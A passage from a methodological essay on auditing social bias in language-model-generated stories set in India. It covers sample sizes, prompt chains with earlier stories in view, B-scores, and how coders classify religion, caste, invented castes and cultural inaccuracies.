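A cheaper solution is to shuffle the list for each request. A set of 100 stories would then contain about 17 for each order. Gillespie similarly named the white man first in half of the requests about the two men and the black man first in the other half. Order did seem to matter, because the stories more often blamed whichever man the prompt named first. A shuffled list would still reveal that religion and caste are among the things to vary, so it would be a stronger hint than "a different story."

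### The objection that users can just ask

Every time Gillespie asked for a story about two men who fall in love, he got one. A developer might argue that the default therefore matters little, because a user who wants a queer love story can ask for one. Gillespie accepts only that such requests work.

His main answer is that visibility matters both for people who want to see themselves represented and for those outside the group, including people who are indifferent or hostile to it and would never ask. He compares the objection to saying that one cable channel with black characters removes the need for them on any other channel.

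He adds that people tend to stick with defaults. Nearly all the responses he received satisfied the prompt, so most users would have had no reason to try again. Unlike a television schedule, generated stories reach people one at a time. If 200 people had sent his love-story prompt, almost all would have received a story about a straight couple, and none would have seen the pattern.

Gillespie also considers having a chatbot ask about the characters before it writes. This would remind users that they are making a choice, but the possible questions are endless (age, race, disability, income and so on), and users might switch to a less demanding product.

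There is also evidence that naming a group in the request changes the kind of story a model writes. *Marked Personas* (2023) compares 30 stories for each of 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. Apart from explicit descriptors, the words typical of the unmarked groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop," while stories about Asian characters featured martial arts. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) found that four open-weight models wrote about a narrower range of topics when the characters were queer, even in social settings where identity had no obvious relevance. A user who asks for a story with a queer couple may therefore get a story about being queer.

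In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues used three models to generate biographies and personas for various occupations. Women appeared more often than men when the prompts left gender open, but the models still described women and men differently. Gillespie's reply therefore seems right about who appears by default, but changing who appears wouldn't by itself correct how the stories portray them.

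### How many stories are enough

If a group appears in a fraction *p* of a model's stories, the chance that *n* independent requests all leave it out is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is where the 3 in 10 million for a 14 percent share and 100 requests came from. The same formula gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a group has failed to appear. Setting the chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

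*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A researcher who finds no Muslim families in 100 stories can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the model's rate for that prompt is below 2.95 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of stories approximates this upper limit.

| Independent requests | 95% upper bound if a group never appears | Margin of error for a group in half of the stories |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | ±22 points |
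| 50 | 5.8% | ±14 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | ±10 points |
| 300 | 1.0% | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±3 points |

Gillespie's counts are more informative than he suggests. Three of the four tools he tested produced no queer love stories in about 50 attempts each. If his account history didn't influence the answers, a rate above roughly 6 percent is implausible for any of those three.

The number of requests needed depends on the size of the group. If a group never appears, twenty requests are just enough to rule out a 14 percent share. Muslims are only about 2 percent of Odisha's population, so a model that matched this share would still produce no Muslim families in 100 stories about 13 percent of the time, which makes their absence from one such set weak evidence. Their absence from all 300 baseline stories set there is much stronger evidence, because such a model would produce that result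 only about 0.2 percent of the time.

Comparing two prompts takes more stories than showing that a group is missing. With 100 stories per prompt and a group that appears in about half of them, a difference of less than 14 percentage points could easily be chance. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many stories.

These formulas apply only to independent requests, and they cover only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. A thousand requests with the same wording give a precise answer about that wording. In the study by Finkley and colleagues, more than half of the feminine characters were cats, so a test with only cats would have produced more feminine characters than a test with only bears, regardless of the number of requests. A researcher who can collect 1,000 stories will usually learn more from ten wordings with 100 requests each than from one wording with 1,000.

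### Settings to record

To repeat a test, another researcher needs to know the following:

- The exact model version. "ChatGPT" meant GPT-3.5 in Gillespie's study, because he used the free version, while paying users already had GPT-4.
- The dates of the requests. Gillespie collected his responses within 17 days because companies often change these tools without notice. Rettberg and Wigers generated their national stories in January 2025 but the comparison set with no nationality in late February, so an unannounced update in between could have affected the comparison.
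- The interface. A chat website may add web searches, account history or the user's location. An API, which lets a program send requests directly to a model, usually gives more control. The company that runs the model also matters. Zheng and colleagues reached Qwen3.7-Max through two providers in uneven proportions, and so couldn't separate the provider's effect from the prompt's.
- The system prompt, which is text that a developer places ahead of the user's request. An instruction there to vary the characters could hide a skew in the underlying model.
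- The temperature, as a number. Finkley and colleagues list a default of 0.7 for Mistral Medium 3.1 and 1.0 for the other five models, so "default settings" can mean different things.
- Refusals and other failures, counted separately for each model and prompt. If a model refuses more often when it starts on a story about a minority, dropping the refusals makes that minority look rarer than it would be in the model's attempts. Refusals also change the weight of each tool in a combined total. Bing's creative mode supplied only 14 of Gillespie's 159 stories about the two men, while ChatGPT and Bard supplied 50 each.

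## Asking for another story with the earlier ones in view

Independent requests measure a model's default portrayal, and requests that include its earlier stories test how easily that portrayal shifts. Seth and colleagues used them to study bias, and other researchers have used similar methods to get more varied answers from models.

### How a chain works

A chain is a series of stories in which the model wrote each one with the earlier ones in view. For weddings in Rajasthan, the procedure could go like this:

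1. Send the unmarked prompt with a fresh context window and save the story.
2. Send the prompt again, followed by the first story and the sentence "Please give me another story." Save the second story.
3. Add the second story to the list and ask for a third. Continue until the chain reaches the planned length.
4. Empty the list and start the next chain.
5. Code every story, recording which chain it belongs to and its position there.

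Independent requests all draw from one distribution, P(story | prompt), which gives the probability of each possible story for that prompt. In a chain, story number *n* comes from a different distribution:

P(story*ₙ* | prompt, story₁, …, story*ₙ*₋₁)

The model stays the same throughout, and only its input changes. Only the first story is generated without earlier stories in the input, so a chain of 100 stories contains just one draw from the baseline distribution.

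The audit's history prompts have a placeholder for a "list of stories," and Seth and colleagues say they didn't reset the model's memory between these requests. The list therefore probably grew to include every earlier story. All 99 earlier stories would have fit in GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token context window, since they take roughly 66,000 tokens at about three-quarters of an English word per token. But the paper doesn't specify several details that affect what the results mean: whether the model saw the whole list, how many chains produced each set of 100 stories, and whether the list started empty or with the baseline stories.

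### Imitation and avoidance

A model that can see its earlier stories may copy them, because much of what language models learn is to continue patterns. It may instead avoid repeating them, because the prompt is a request for something new.

The more often a sentence has appeared in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) examines this form of imitation, known as self-reinforcement, and finds that repeating a single token is enough to trigger it. The models it tested included the OPT family, which was not trained to follow instructions, so a modern chatbot may be less prone to the effect.

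Newer models still copy in some situations. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models their own earlier solutions to a problem and had them try again. The models reasoned much less than when they started fresh, and they tended to change little or repeat a solution word for word. On one programming problem, the fifth, seventh and eighth attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro contained the same code, even though the model kept receiving the same error message. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models replied to each other without any instructions. Many of the conversations eventually became repetitive, and both models then kept producing similar text. Neither experiment is much like asking for another story, since a programming problem has a right answer and the two chatting models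 had no reason to vary what they wrote.

Avoidance is easiest to see when models produce random values. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) had models draw from a specified distribution while showing them their previous draws. When the models saw all their previous draws, successive values were almost as uncorrelated as those from independent requests. When they saw only the last one, the values were strongly correlated, and the correlation switched between negative and positive from one step to the next, as it does when high and low values alternate. A model that saw only its last wedding story might alternate between two kinds of families in the same way. The mix would look balanced, but only because the researcher had shown the model just one earlier story.

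A model that can't see its earlier answers can't deliberately avoid repeating them. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes asking a model for five exam questions 200 times, clearing the conversation each time. About 34 percent of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of ones in the first 50. Every request started from an empty context, so the last batch came from the same distribution as the first, and any two sets of 50 batches should overlap about as much. The paper's description of this result as a progressive loss of diversity is therefore misleading.

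### A toy model of a chain

A simple model shows how these effects can mislead a researcher. Suppose every story is about either a dominant group or some other group. Let *s* be the dominant group's share of the stories so far, counted as zero before the first story. The chance that the next story is about the dominant group is

chance = *b* − *ks*

Here *b* is the baseline chance, which independent requests would measure, and *k* is the strength of the reaction to history. A positive *k* means avoidance, a negative *k* means imitation, and zero means that history has no effect. The share stops moving once the chance of another dominant-group story equals the share so far. Setting *s* = *b* − *ks* and solving gives

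*s* = *b* / (1 + *k*)

The table shows, for three imaginary models, the average percent chance that a story at different positions in a chain is about the dominant group.

| Position in the chain | *b* = 0.9, *k* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.6, *k* = 0 | *b* = 0.3, *k* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| 3 | 56 | 60 | 49 |
| 5 | 59 | 60 | 52 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 58 |

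Over 100 stories, the dominant group's average share is 60 percent for the first two models and 57 percent for the third, even though the three behave differently. The first has a strong default that shifts easily, and the second has a weaker default that doesn't shift at all. The third rarely writes about the dominant group by default, and the group becomes a majority only because the model imitates its own stories. Independent requests would distinguish the three models, with shares of 90, 60 and 30 percent. A chain without this baseline therefore reveals very little about persistence.

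Another problem with strong imitation is that two chains with the same prompt could come out very differently. Pólya's urn, a classic thought experiment in probability, illustrates this. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls always settles at some value, but as *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains, that value is random. One urn may end up 20 percent red and another 85 percent. In the toy model, this roughly corresponds to *b* = 0 and *k* = −1, where the chance of a group equals its share so far. If a real model imitated itself this strongly, the first few stories could decide the makeup of the other 95.

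In the toy model, the result also depends on how the audit built its lists. Suppose the researchers had shown the first model the same baseline stories with every request, instead of a list that grew. The dominant group's share of that list would stay at about 90 percent, so each new story would have a 45 percent chance of being about the group (0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9). A growing list gives 60 percent, because new stories about other groups reduce the dominant group's share of the list, and the model then avoids that group less.

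Some of the audit's results are hard to explain by the model avoiding groups it has already used in a growing list of stories. In the death stories from Rajasthan, the share of General castes fell from 78 percent to 7 percent with the implicit prompt. If the model were only avoiding whichever group it had used most, General castes should have become more likely again once they were rare. The toy model would need a *k* of about 10 to match these numbers, which would make some of its probabilities negative.

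A fixed list of baseline stories could produce such a large drop. So could a chain in which the model switched to other castes early and then imitated its own stories. The model may also have been avoiding individual castes, such as Rajputs, rather than the broad administrative groups. If it chose a new caste each time, each group's share would depend on how many of its castes the model could name, which has little to do with how many people belong to them. The order in which the castes appeared would help distinguish these explanations.

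### What happens with short answers

The effect of history is easier to measure when the answer is a single word or number. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models each question in 30 independent requests and also 30 times in a row in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. They did ten runs for each question and shuffled the answer options each time. They never asked for a different answer, so any change came from the history alone.

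For each answer *a*, they calculated a score:

B-score(*a*) = *P*single(*a*) − *P*multi(*a*)

*P*single is the fraction of independent requests that produce the answer, and *P*multi is the fraction of turns in the conversation that produce it. For example, when asked for a random digit, GPT-4o gave 7 in about 70 percent of independent requests but only about 10 percent of conversation turns, so the score for 7 is about 0.6.

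The 36 questions covered nine topics, including gender, race and politics, with four types of question for each. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the answer that was most common in the independent requests.

| Type of question | Example | Independent requests | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Pick one of four first names at random | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Subjective | Suggest one of the four names for a son | 0.89 | 0.68 |
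| Hard | Which of four actors had five Best Actor nominations? | 0.68 | 0.39 |

On easy factual questions, the models almost always gave the correct answer either way. Answers to the random questions were close to an even split, which would be 0.25 for each of four options. On subjective questions, GPT-4o kept a clear favorite. The other models showed the same pattern on average. Across all eight models, the mean score of the top answer was 0.41 for random questions and 0.27 for subjective ones.

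Raising the temperature reduced GPT-4o's bias toward 7 less than showing it its earlier answers did. In 1,000 independent requests at a temperature of 1.5, it still chose 7 about 40 percent of the time. Vo and colleagues point out that a higher temperature adds randomness without regard to earlier answers, while a model given a history of 7s can use it to choose a different number.

They also tried four models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. They used questions that don't contain enough information to answer, and removed the "unknown" option so that the model had to choose one of two people or groups. The models strongly favored one option in both settings, choosing it in an average of 94 percent of independent answers and 77 percent of answers in a conversation.

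A story request partly resembles both the random and the subjective questions. Two of the subjective questions come closest. One asks for a sentence describing a mathematician, "male or female," and the other for a sentence describing the CEO of a tech company, with four racial groups to choose from. As in a story, the identity is part of a longer text. But these questions list the options, so it is clear what can vary. The audit's religion prompts list no options, so a new story can differ from the last one without a change of religion. The near-even split on random questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model will vary religion across wedding stories.

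The audit's results fit this view. Showing the model its earlier stories hardly changed the Hindu share in three of the four states. The average drop for General castes corresponds to a B-score of 0.39 for the implicit prompt and 0.35 for the explicit one.

The score can be misleading for stories. Vo and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of bias and suggest that a score near zero can indicate a genuine preference. But if every wedding story is Hindu whether or not the earlier stories are in view, the score is zero even though the skew is as persistent as it could be. Reporting both shares is better than reporting only the difference between them.

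### What happens with longer answers

History also increases variety in longer answers. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, compared four ways to get eight answers to the same request from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. They used 100 requests that included riddles, stories, recommendations and dice rolls:

- Resampling sends the same prompt again as an independent request.
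- Paraphrasing rewords the prompt each time.
- A system prompt tells the model that it produces unique answers.
- In-context regeneration keeps all the earlier answers in the conversation and asks for a different one.

For comparison, eight of the researchers wrote their own answers to every request. All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so Zhang and colleagues regard their answers as a rough lower bound on human diversity. In-context regeneration was the only method that roughly matched the variety of these answers. Paraphrasing and the system prompt increased variety only slightly.

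The system prompt's weak effect suggests that a general instruction to be original does much less than showing the model what not to repeat. But the comparison covers only eight answers per request, so it can't show what happens by the fiftieth story. The measure also counts how many answers differ in a way that would matter to a user, without checking who appears in them. Eight stories with different plots would get a perfect score even if all eight weddings were Hindu.

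Greater variety can also mean lower quality. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, used a conversation of this kind as one of the baselines for their method. They tested it on four sets of tasks with three small open-weight models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
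| Independent requests | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| One conversation, asking for a different answer each time | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.94 |
| A system prompt picked at random from ten optimized ones | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Novelty here means distance from the model's ordinary answers, so independent requests score close to the minimum almost by definition. The conversation made the answers more varied but lowered their quality to 3, which the scoring guide defines as competent and on task. The third row shows the researchers' own method, in which an automated search finds ten system prompts that make the model behave in different ways, and each answer uses one of them. This method did better than the conversation on all three measures without using any conversation history.

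If quality also falls over a long chain of ritual stories, the later ones may be vaguer or contain more mistakes. A researcher who saw more minority families late in a chain would then have to check whether the stories about them were worse.

These studies ran their chains on older or smaller models than the best ones available in late 2026, but newer models still have strong defaults. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to "write a story" 20,000 times, and half of the stories contained a lighthouse. Chains could show whether such a default persists when the model is asked for another story. Lighthouses would make a good comparison for religion, because they are easy to count and there is no obvious reason for a model to keep repeating them. If asking for another story removed the lighthouses but not the Hindu priests, a general failure to vary would be a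 less likely explanation for the persistence of religion.

### Choosing the form of the history

A researcher can paste the earlier stories into a single prompt, as in the audit, or ask for each new story within one conversation, as Vo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. In a conversation, the earlier stories appear as the model's own replies, whereas in a pasted list they are part of the user's message, and only the user's claim indicates that the model wrote them. A conversation is closer to ordinary use, but a pasted list makes it easier to reorder or replace stories. Running a few chains both ways would show whether the choice affects the results.

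A third option is to ask for several stories at once. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a prompt that requests a numbered set of answers, each "meaningfully distinct from the others." The model still writes the second story with the first in its context, so this is a chain inside a single response. But the request for a whole set is there from the start, which is a stronger hint than "another story." The stories can also get shorter. With a related method that asks for several answers and an estimated probability for each, they shrank to single sentences until the researchers set a target of 400 words.

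In the audit, asking for a "different" story worked no better than asking for "another," but both requests combine the effect of seeing old stories with the effect of being asked for a new one. A researcher could separate these effects by adding a version that shows the old stories and then just repeats the original prompt, as Vo and colleagues did with their questions.

Other controls can show which part of the history matters:

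- An unrelated history replaces the wedding stories with equally long stories on another subject, such as train journeys. If the castes change anyway, the cause may be the length of the prompt and not the earlier weddings.
- A shuffled history contains the same stories in a different order. If the results change, the model is probably reacting more to some positions in the list, such as the most recent stories.
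- A composed history has a mix of groups that the researcher has chosen. One list might contain ten stories about Hindu weddings, another ten about Muslim weddings, and a third five of each.

The composed history measures the reaction to history directly. The researcher sends 100 independent requests with each list and counts the Hindu stories in the responses. In the toy model, the result is *b* for the list with no Hindu stories and *b* − *k* for the list with only Hindu stories, so the difference is *k*. If the all-Hindu list leads to fewer Hindu stories than the all-Muslim list, avoidance is stronger than imitation, and if it leads to more, the reverse is true. The requests don't build on one another, so the margins of error for independent requests apply again. The lists should have similar plots and writing quality, or the model may be reacting to those instead of religion. Using several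 lists for each mix would reduce this risk.

### Chain length and cost

Long chains are expensive because the model has to reread everything for each new story. In a chain of 100 stories with 500 words each, the second request includes 500 words of history, the third 1,000, and the hundredth 49,500. By the end, the chain itself is 50,000 words long, and the total amount of history the model has read is

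500 × (1 + 2 + … + 99) = 2,475,000 words

The audit has 48 sets of stories from history prompts. If each set was a single chain with the full list of earlier stories in view, GPT-4 Turbo processed about 119 million words of its own stories. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverse, not Short* that the cost of this kind of prompting rises quickly as the context gets longer. Doubling the length of a chain roughly quadruples the number of words the model has to process.

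| Design for 100 stories | Words of history read | Stories at each position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chain of 100 | 2,475,000 | 1 |
| 5 chains of 20 | 475,000 | 5 |
| 10 chains of 10 | 225,000 | 10 |
| 20 chains of 5 | 100,000 | 20 |

Short chains are also faster because separate chains can run at the same time. Within a chain, each story can be generated only after the previous one, a limitation that *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* also points out. More importantly, running several chains shows whether the outcome varies between them. With a single chain, a researcher can't distinguish a typical result from an accident of its first few stories. The stories in a chain also depend on one another, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 independent ones.

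A few long chains are still worth running. A model might write about its most familiar kinds of weddings first and reach Muslim or tribal families only after 30 stories. Ten chains of ten stories would miss this. A sensible plan is to run 20 or more chains of about ten stories, then three or four long ones to see whether later stories differ.

### Plotting the share by position

A single percentage for a chain combines stories written under very different conditions, since the model had one earlier story in view when it wrote the second and 99 when it wrote the hundredth. Plotting the group's share at each position is more informative, with the share from independent requests as a baseline. If there are few chains, averaging over blocks of five or ten positions makes the curve easier to read.

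A default's share of the stories drops over the first few positions and then levels off if the default has little persistence, like the first model in the toy example, but stays flat if the default is persistent. If the share drifts steadily in one direction, the model may be imitating its earlier stories or running out of familiar options. When separate chains level off at very different values, imitation is the more likely cause, and the chains' average describes none of them well.

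This would be a useful way to reanalyze the audit. Among the death stories from Odisha written with the explicit prompt, 97 percent had a religion in the "Other" category. If those stories came from a growing chain, the switch away from Hindu stories must have happened almost immediately, because only about three in 100 were Hindu. A fixed list of baseline stories could have had the same effect, since most of them described Hindu funerals that each new story could avoid. The same question applies to the Rajasthan death stories. If the published data preserve the order in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the stories, other researchers could look for these patterns.

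### Whether people ask for stories this way

Few people ask a chatbot for 100 wedding stories in one conversation, so it isn't clear how much long chains reveal about ordinary use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) provides some evidence from about 573,000 English-language conversations that people had with free versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, after agreeing to share them for research. About 34 percent of the conversations involved fiction, but a small number of enthusiasts account for much of that. The share falls to 7.1 percent when only one conversation per user is counted.

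Among users with at least two conversations about fiction, an average of 42 percent of their opening prompts repeated or nearly repeated others they had sent. The average was 69 percent for the top 2 percent of users by number of conversations, and 85 percent for the ten most prolific. Gupta and colleagues call some of these users "infinite story demanders" because they ask for versions of the same story again and again, sometimes for months.

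However, most of this repetition doesn't form chains. The researchers compared prompts that opened separate conversations, where the chatbot had no access to the earlier stories. The most prolific user started almost the same story, about a video game character going into labor at school, thousands of times. This person often reused the same prompt in a new conversation, apparently until a response was worth building on. This "re-rolling," as gamers call it, is much closer to independent requests than to a history prompt, so the baseline may be the better guide to what heavy users see.

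Some users did continue within a conversation. One wrote dozens of versions of a time-travel romance and sometimes asked for a further chapter, such as one where the couple has a son. But asking for a sequel differs from asking for another story, because a sequel keeps the same characters and therefore their identities. Gupta and colleagues didn't measure how often people ask for a new story in the same conversation, so their figures can't show how common the audit's history prompts are in practice.

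The median opening prompt for fiction was also much longer than the audit's baseline prompt, at 103 words compared with about 16. People who write long prompts often specify the characters, their backgrounds and much of the plot, so the model has fewer identities to fill in. The model's defaults still matter for the details they omit, including the minor characters. The users in this dataset probably aren't typical either, since they found the chatbots on a website for machine-learning developers and didn't need an account.

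A teacher who needs several stories for a class, or a parent who wants one more at bedtime, might well ask for "another one" in the same conversation. They would probably stop after a handful, so the second to fifth stories in a chain are the most relevant to everyday use. Later stories are mainly useful for measuring how far a model's default can move.

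## Coding religion, caste and factual accuracy

Someone has to read each story and decide which religion or caste it depicts, because the stories aren't labeled. These decisions affect every share in the audit and determine whether a community the model made up counts as diversity.

### The audit's three rounds of coding

Seth and colleagues coded the stories in three rounds:

1. They noted the evidence. In the stories for the religion results, they looked for the names of rituals, deities, sacred texts and places of worship. In the stories for the caste results, they looked for the names of castes.
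2. They assigned the groups. A story counted as Hindu if it mentioned a Hindu ritual, god or text, or something mainly associated with Hinduism, and as Muslim if it mentioned an Islamic ritual or a mosque. For caste, they looked up each name in official lists from the central and state governments.
3. They searched the web for castes that weren't on the lists. If they found no close match, they marked the caste as a hallucination, the usual term for something false that a model presents as fact.

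The coders needed only the first two rounds to code the birth story about the Dhobi in Uttar Pradesh. In the story, Shambhu, who leads a village's Dhobi community, welcomes his first granddaughter, Jyoti. The coders noted "Dhobi" and found it on the state's Scheduled Caste list.

In a death story from the same state, a man named Rajiv washes his father's body with water from the Ganges, and the family belongs to the "Dashkumar" caste. The coders couldn't find this name on the lists or the web, so they marked it as invented. The story is set in Bijnor, a real district, and a reader who didn't know the state's castes would have no reason to doubt it.

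A name missing from the SC, ST and OBC lists could belong to a General caste or to no caste at all, and the coders use a web search to tell which. Brahmins are easy to find online, but a small, marginalized caste may be missing from both the lists and the web, and the coders would then record a real community as invented.

### Stories without a clear religion

Seth and colleagues labeled roughly 8 percent of the stories uncertain. In one of them, Mohan and Malti celebrate the birth of their son, Ravi, with a "Saathiya" ceremony on his sixth day. The family prays to "the Gods," and the house smells of *sattu*, a roasted flour. The coders found nothing substantive about such a ceremony and decided that no detail clearly indicated one religion.

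Many readers would guess from the names and the plural "Gods" that this family is Hindu. *Sathiya* is also a word for the swastika in Hindi and Gujarati, and the swastika is an auspicious sign for Hindus and Jains. A coder who made that connection would probably have at least ruled out a Muslim family. So the number of uncertain stories depends partly on what the coders know and whether their rules let them use names.

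Customs that several religions share can cause the opposite error. The audit's rules treat *prasad* (food offered in worship and then shared) and *aarti* as Hindu. But Sikh temples also hand out *prasad*, and Jains perform *aarti*, so the rules could misclassify a story with no other religious signs.

Leaving out uncertain stories can change the results. If a group has a share *s* of the coded stories and a fraction *u* of all the stories is uncertain, the group's true share lies between

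*s*(1 − *u*) and *s*(1 − *u*) + *u*

The lower limit applies if none of the uncertain stories are about the group, and the upper limit applies if all of them are. The table shows both limits for three of the audit's results, supposing that 8 percent of the stories in each set were uncertain.

| Set of stories | Group | Population (%) | Share of coded stories (%) | Possible share of all stories (%) |
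|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings, Uttar Pradesh, any prompt | Muslim | 19 | 0 | 0–8 |
| Deaths, Rajasthan, implicit prompt | Hindu | 88 | 91 | 84–92 |
| Deaths, Odisha, explicit prompt | Hindu | 94 | 3 | 3–11 |

The shortage of Muslims in Uttar Pradesh and of Hindus in Odisha would remain even in the worst case, but the small Hindu excess in Rajasthan might not. But the uncertain stories may not be spread evenly. If 25 of 100 wedding stories from Uttar Pradesh were uncertain, the upper limit for Muslims would be 25 percent, more than their share of the population.

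Across the whole audit, too, the uncertain stories could in theory account for the entire shortage of stories about Muslims. If 8.5 percent of the 3,600 stories coded for religion were uncertain, that is about 306 stories, and the shortage is about 300. This is very unlikely if most of the uncertain stories resemble the one about Ravi, but readers can't check without a count for each set. A repeat of the audit should report uncertain stories as a separate category, as Finkley and colleagues did for animals of unstated gender.

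### Castes that are hard to classify

India has no single national list of castes (Sharma, 2026, *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*). A national commission keeps the central list of OBCs state by state, and the states also keep their own. These lists don't fully match, according to *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* (Chandramouli, 2026). The same caste name can therefore belong to different groups depending on the state and the list. Seth and colleagues used both central and state lists but don't explain what they did when the two differed. A simple rule would be to use the list of the state where the story is set.

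A family's religion can also change its group. Only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can have SC status, while people of any religion can have ST status. A coder who looked up only "Dhobi" could therefore wrongly code a Muslim Dhobi family as SC. This error has little effect on the results when a model almost never writes about Muslims, but it would matter for other models.

In a 2011 government survey, people could give any answer when asked for their caste. Chandramouli reports that the survey produced several hundred thousand different entries, including spelling variants, surnames, clans and occupations, and that the government never released the caste data. He recommends settling and testing the coding rules before the next count begins. That is good advice for story audits too, because a model may describe a family as "warriors" or "potters" without naming a caste.

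Weddings need a further rule because the bride and groom may belong to different groups. If a story with a General bride and an SC groom counts toward both groups, the shares can add up to more than 100 percent. Coding each partner separately and dividing by the number of people, which is 200 for 100 weddings, avoids this.

### Invented castes and rituals

The rate of invention varied greatly between states.

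| State | Invented caste names | Stories with invented rituals |
|---|---|---|
| Odisha | 18.2% | 96 |
| Tamil Nadu | 4.9% | 32 |
| Rajasthan | 2.8% | 61 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 2.4% | 26 |

Invented castes were more than seven times as common for Odisha as for Uttar Pradesh. Rajasthan had few invented castes but the second-highest number of invented rituals, so researchers can't estimate one kind of error from the other.

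Asking for variety may lead a model to invent more community names. Once it has written about the communities that appear most often in its training data, it must use names that are rarer in that data, and a plausible-sounding combination of syllables may then be as likely as a real name. Seth and colleagues make a similar connection for Odisha, where inventions were most common and requests for variety led to many stories about unnamed tribes.

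But the published rates are for whole states, so they don't show whether the history prompts led to more inventions than the baseline prompt. Odisha's high rate could also mean that GPT-4 Turbo was trained on less text about Odisha. Counting inventions separately for each prompt and each position in a chain would help distinguish these explanations.

Including invented castes in the total also lowers the shares of real castes. Suppose 18 of 100 stories name an invented caste and 41 name a General caste. General castes then have 41 percent of all the stories but 50 percent of the 82 about real castes. It is best to report both figures and not to count invented castes as diversity, since they represent no real group.

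### Mistakes about real customs

A story can name a real community and still get its customs wrong. In the audit's story about Aarav, the baby wears a *mundavalya* across his forehead, which the coders noted as one sign that the family was Hindu. But a participant in the TALES study by Bhagat and colleagues objected when a wedding guest wore this Maharashtrian ornament, because only the bride and groom wear it. If the participant is right, the coders identified Aarav's religion correctly, but the story is inaccurate because it gives a baby in Varanasi a wedding ornament from another state.

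TALES examines this kind of error systematically. Bhagat and colleagues began by holding three focus groups of three people each and surveying another 15 people individually, all from an academic institution in India. The participants read English stories by GPT-4 about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in their own regions and marked whatever seemed wrong. The researchers used these comments to develop seven categories of misrepresentation.

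| Category | Example from a story |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya* |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for a single wedding |
| Cliché | Students in Rajasthan wear festival clothes to school |
| Oversimplification | A meal is just "Kolkata fish curry," with no specific dish |
| Factual error | A desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur |
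| Linguistic inaccuracy | A character uses a word for an uncle to refer to her aunt |
| Logical error | The priest at a Hindu temple is called Father Thomas |

They then recruited 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages to look for these errors in stories about the places they knew. Each annotator read five stories of about 1,000 words, in English or one of 13 Indian languages. The 540 stories came from six models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Aya 32B.

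The annotators found misrepresentations in 88 percent of the stories, with an average of 5.4 per story. Stories about places with fewer than 100,000 people typically had one more misrepresentation than stories about cities of over a million. Stories in Indian languages had many more than stories in English, and those in the languages with the least digital text had about four times as many. Most of that increase was in linguistic errors. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in these languages, probably because the stories contained fewer cultural details to get wrong.

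The amount of detail also affects comparisons between models, because a model can look accurate by writing vague stories. Llama 3.3 had the fewest misrepresentations per story, at 3.5 against 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Llama's stories averaged 46 culturally specific items, such as foods, clothes and rituals, and it misrepresented 8.6 percent of them. Gemini's stories averaged 87 items, with 4.5 percent misrepresented, so more detail doesn't have to mean a higher error rate.

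Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the models made these errors because they lacked the relevant knowledge. One story placed a statue of the soldier Paona Brajabashi at a polo ground, and the annotator pointed out that it stands in a war memorial. GPT-4.1 turned comments like this into questions, such as where in Manipur the statue is, and 61 people checked and corrected the questions. The six models answered an average of 76.9 percent of the 568 English questions correctly, and 59.8 percent of the 1,115 questions in Indian languages. On English questions based on its own errors, each model still got between 71 and 87 percent right.

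Models often correctly answer questions about customs that they misdescribe in stories. The percentages probably overstate their knowledge, because 43 percent of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, which makes guessing easier. The share was 28 percent for the Indian languages, so part of the gap between the English and Indian-language scores may come from the question format. The test concerns details within a story, so it can't explain why a model leaves out a whole group.

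### Who does the coding

The audit's six authors all identify with the General category. This probably makes little difference when a coder looks up "Dhobi" on an official list, but it matters more when the coder has to decide whether an unfamiliar ceremony exists or whether a tribal funeral sounds real. Coders who all lack the same knowledge can agree with one another and still be wrong.

Matching annotators to the places in the stories, as Bhagat and colleagues did, is a clear improvement. But they asked annotators about region, age, gender and religion, not caste. A Brahmin from a small town in Odisha may know its festivals well and still miss a mistake about a Dalit family's wedding. Each story had only one annotator, so the 88 percent figure depends on individual judgments about what counts as a cliché or an unlikely event. For questions about caste or tribal customs, researchers should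 include coders from the communities in the stories and pay them to review both doubtful and routine cases.

### Whether a language model can do the coding

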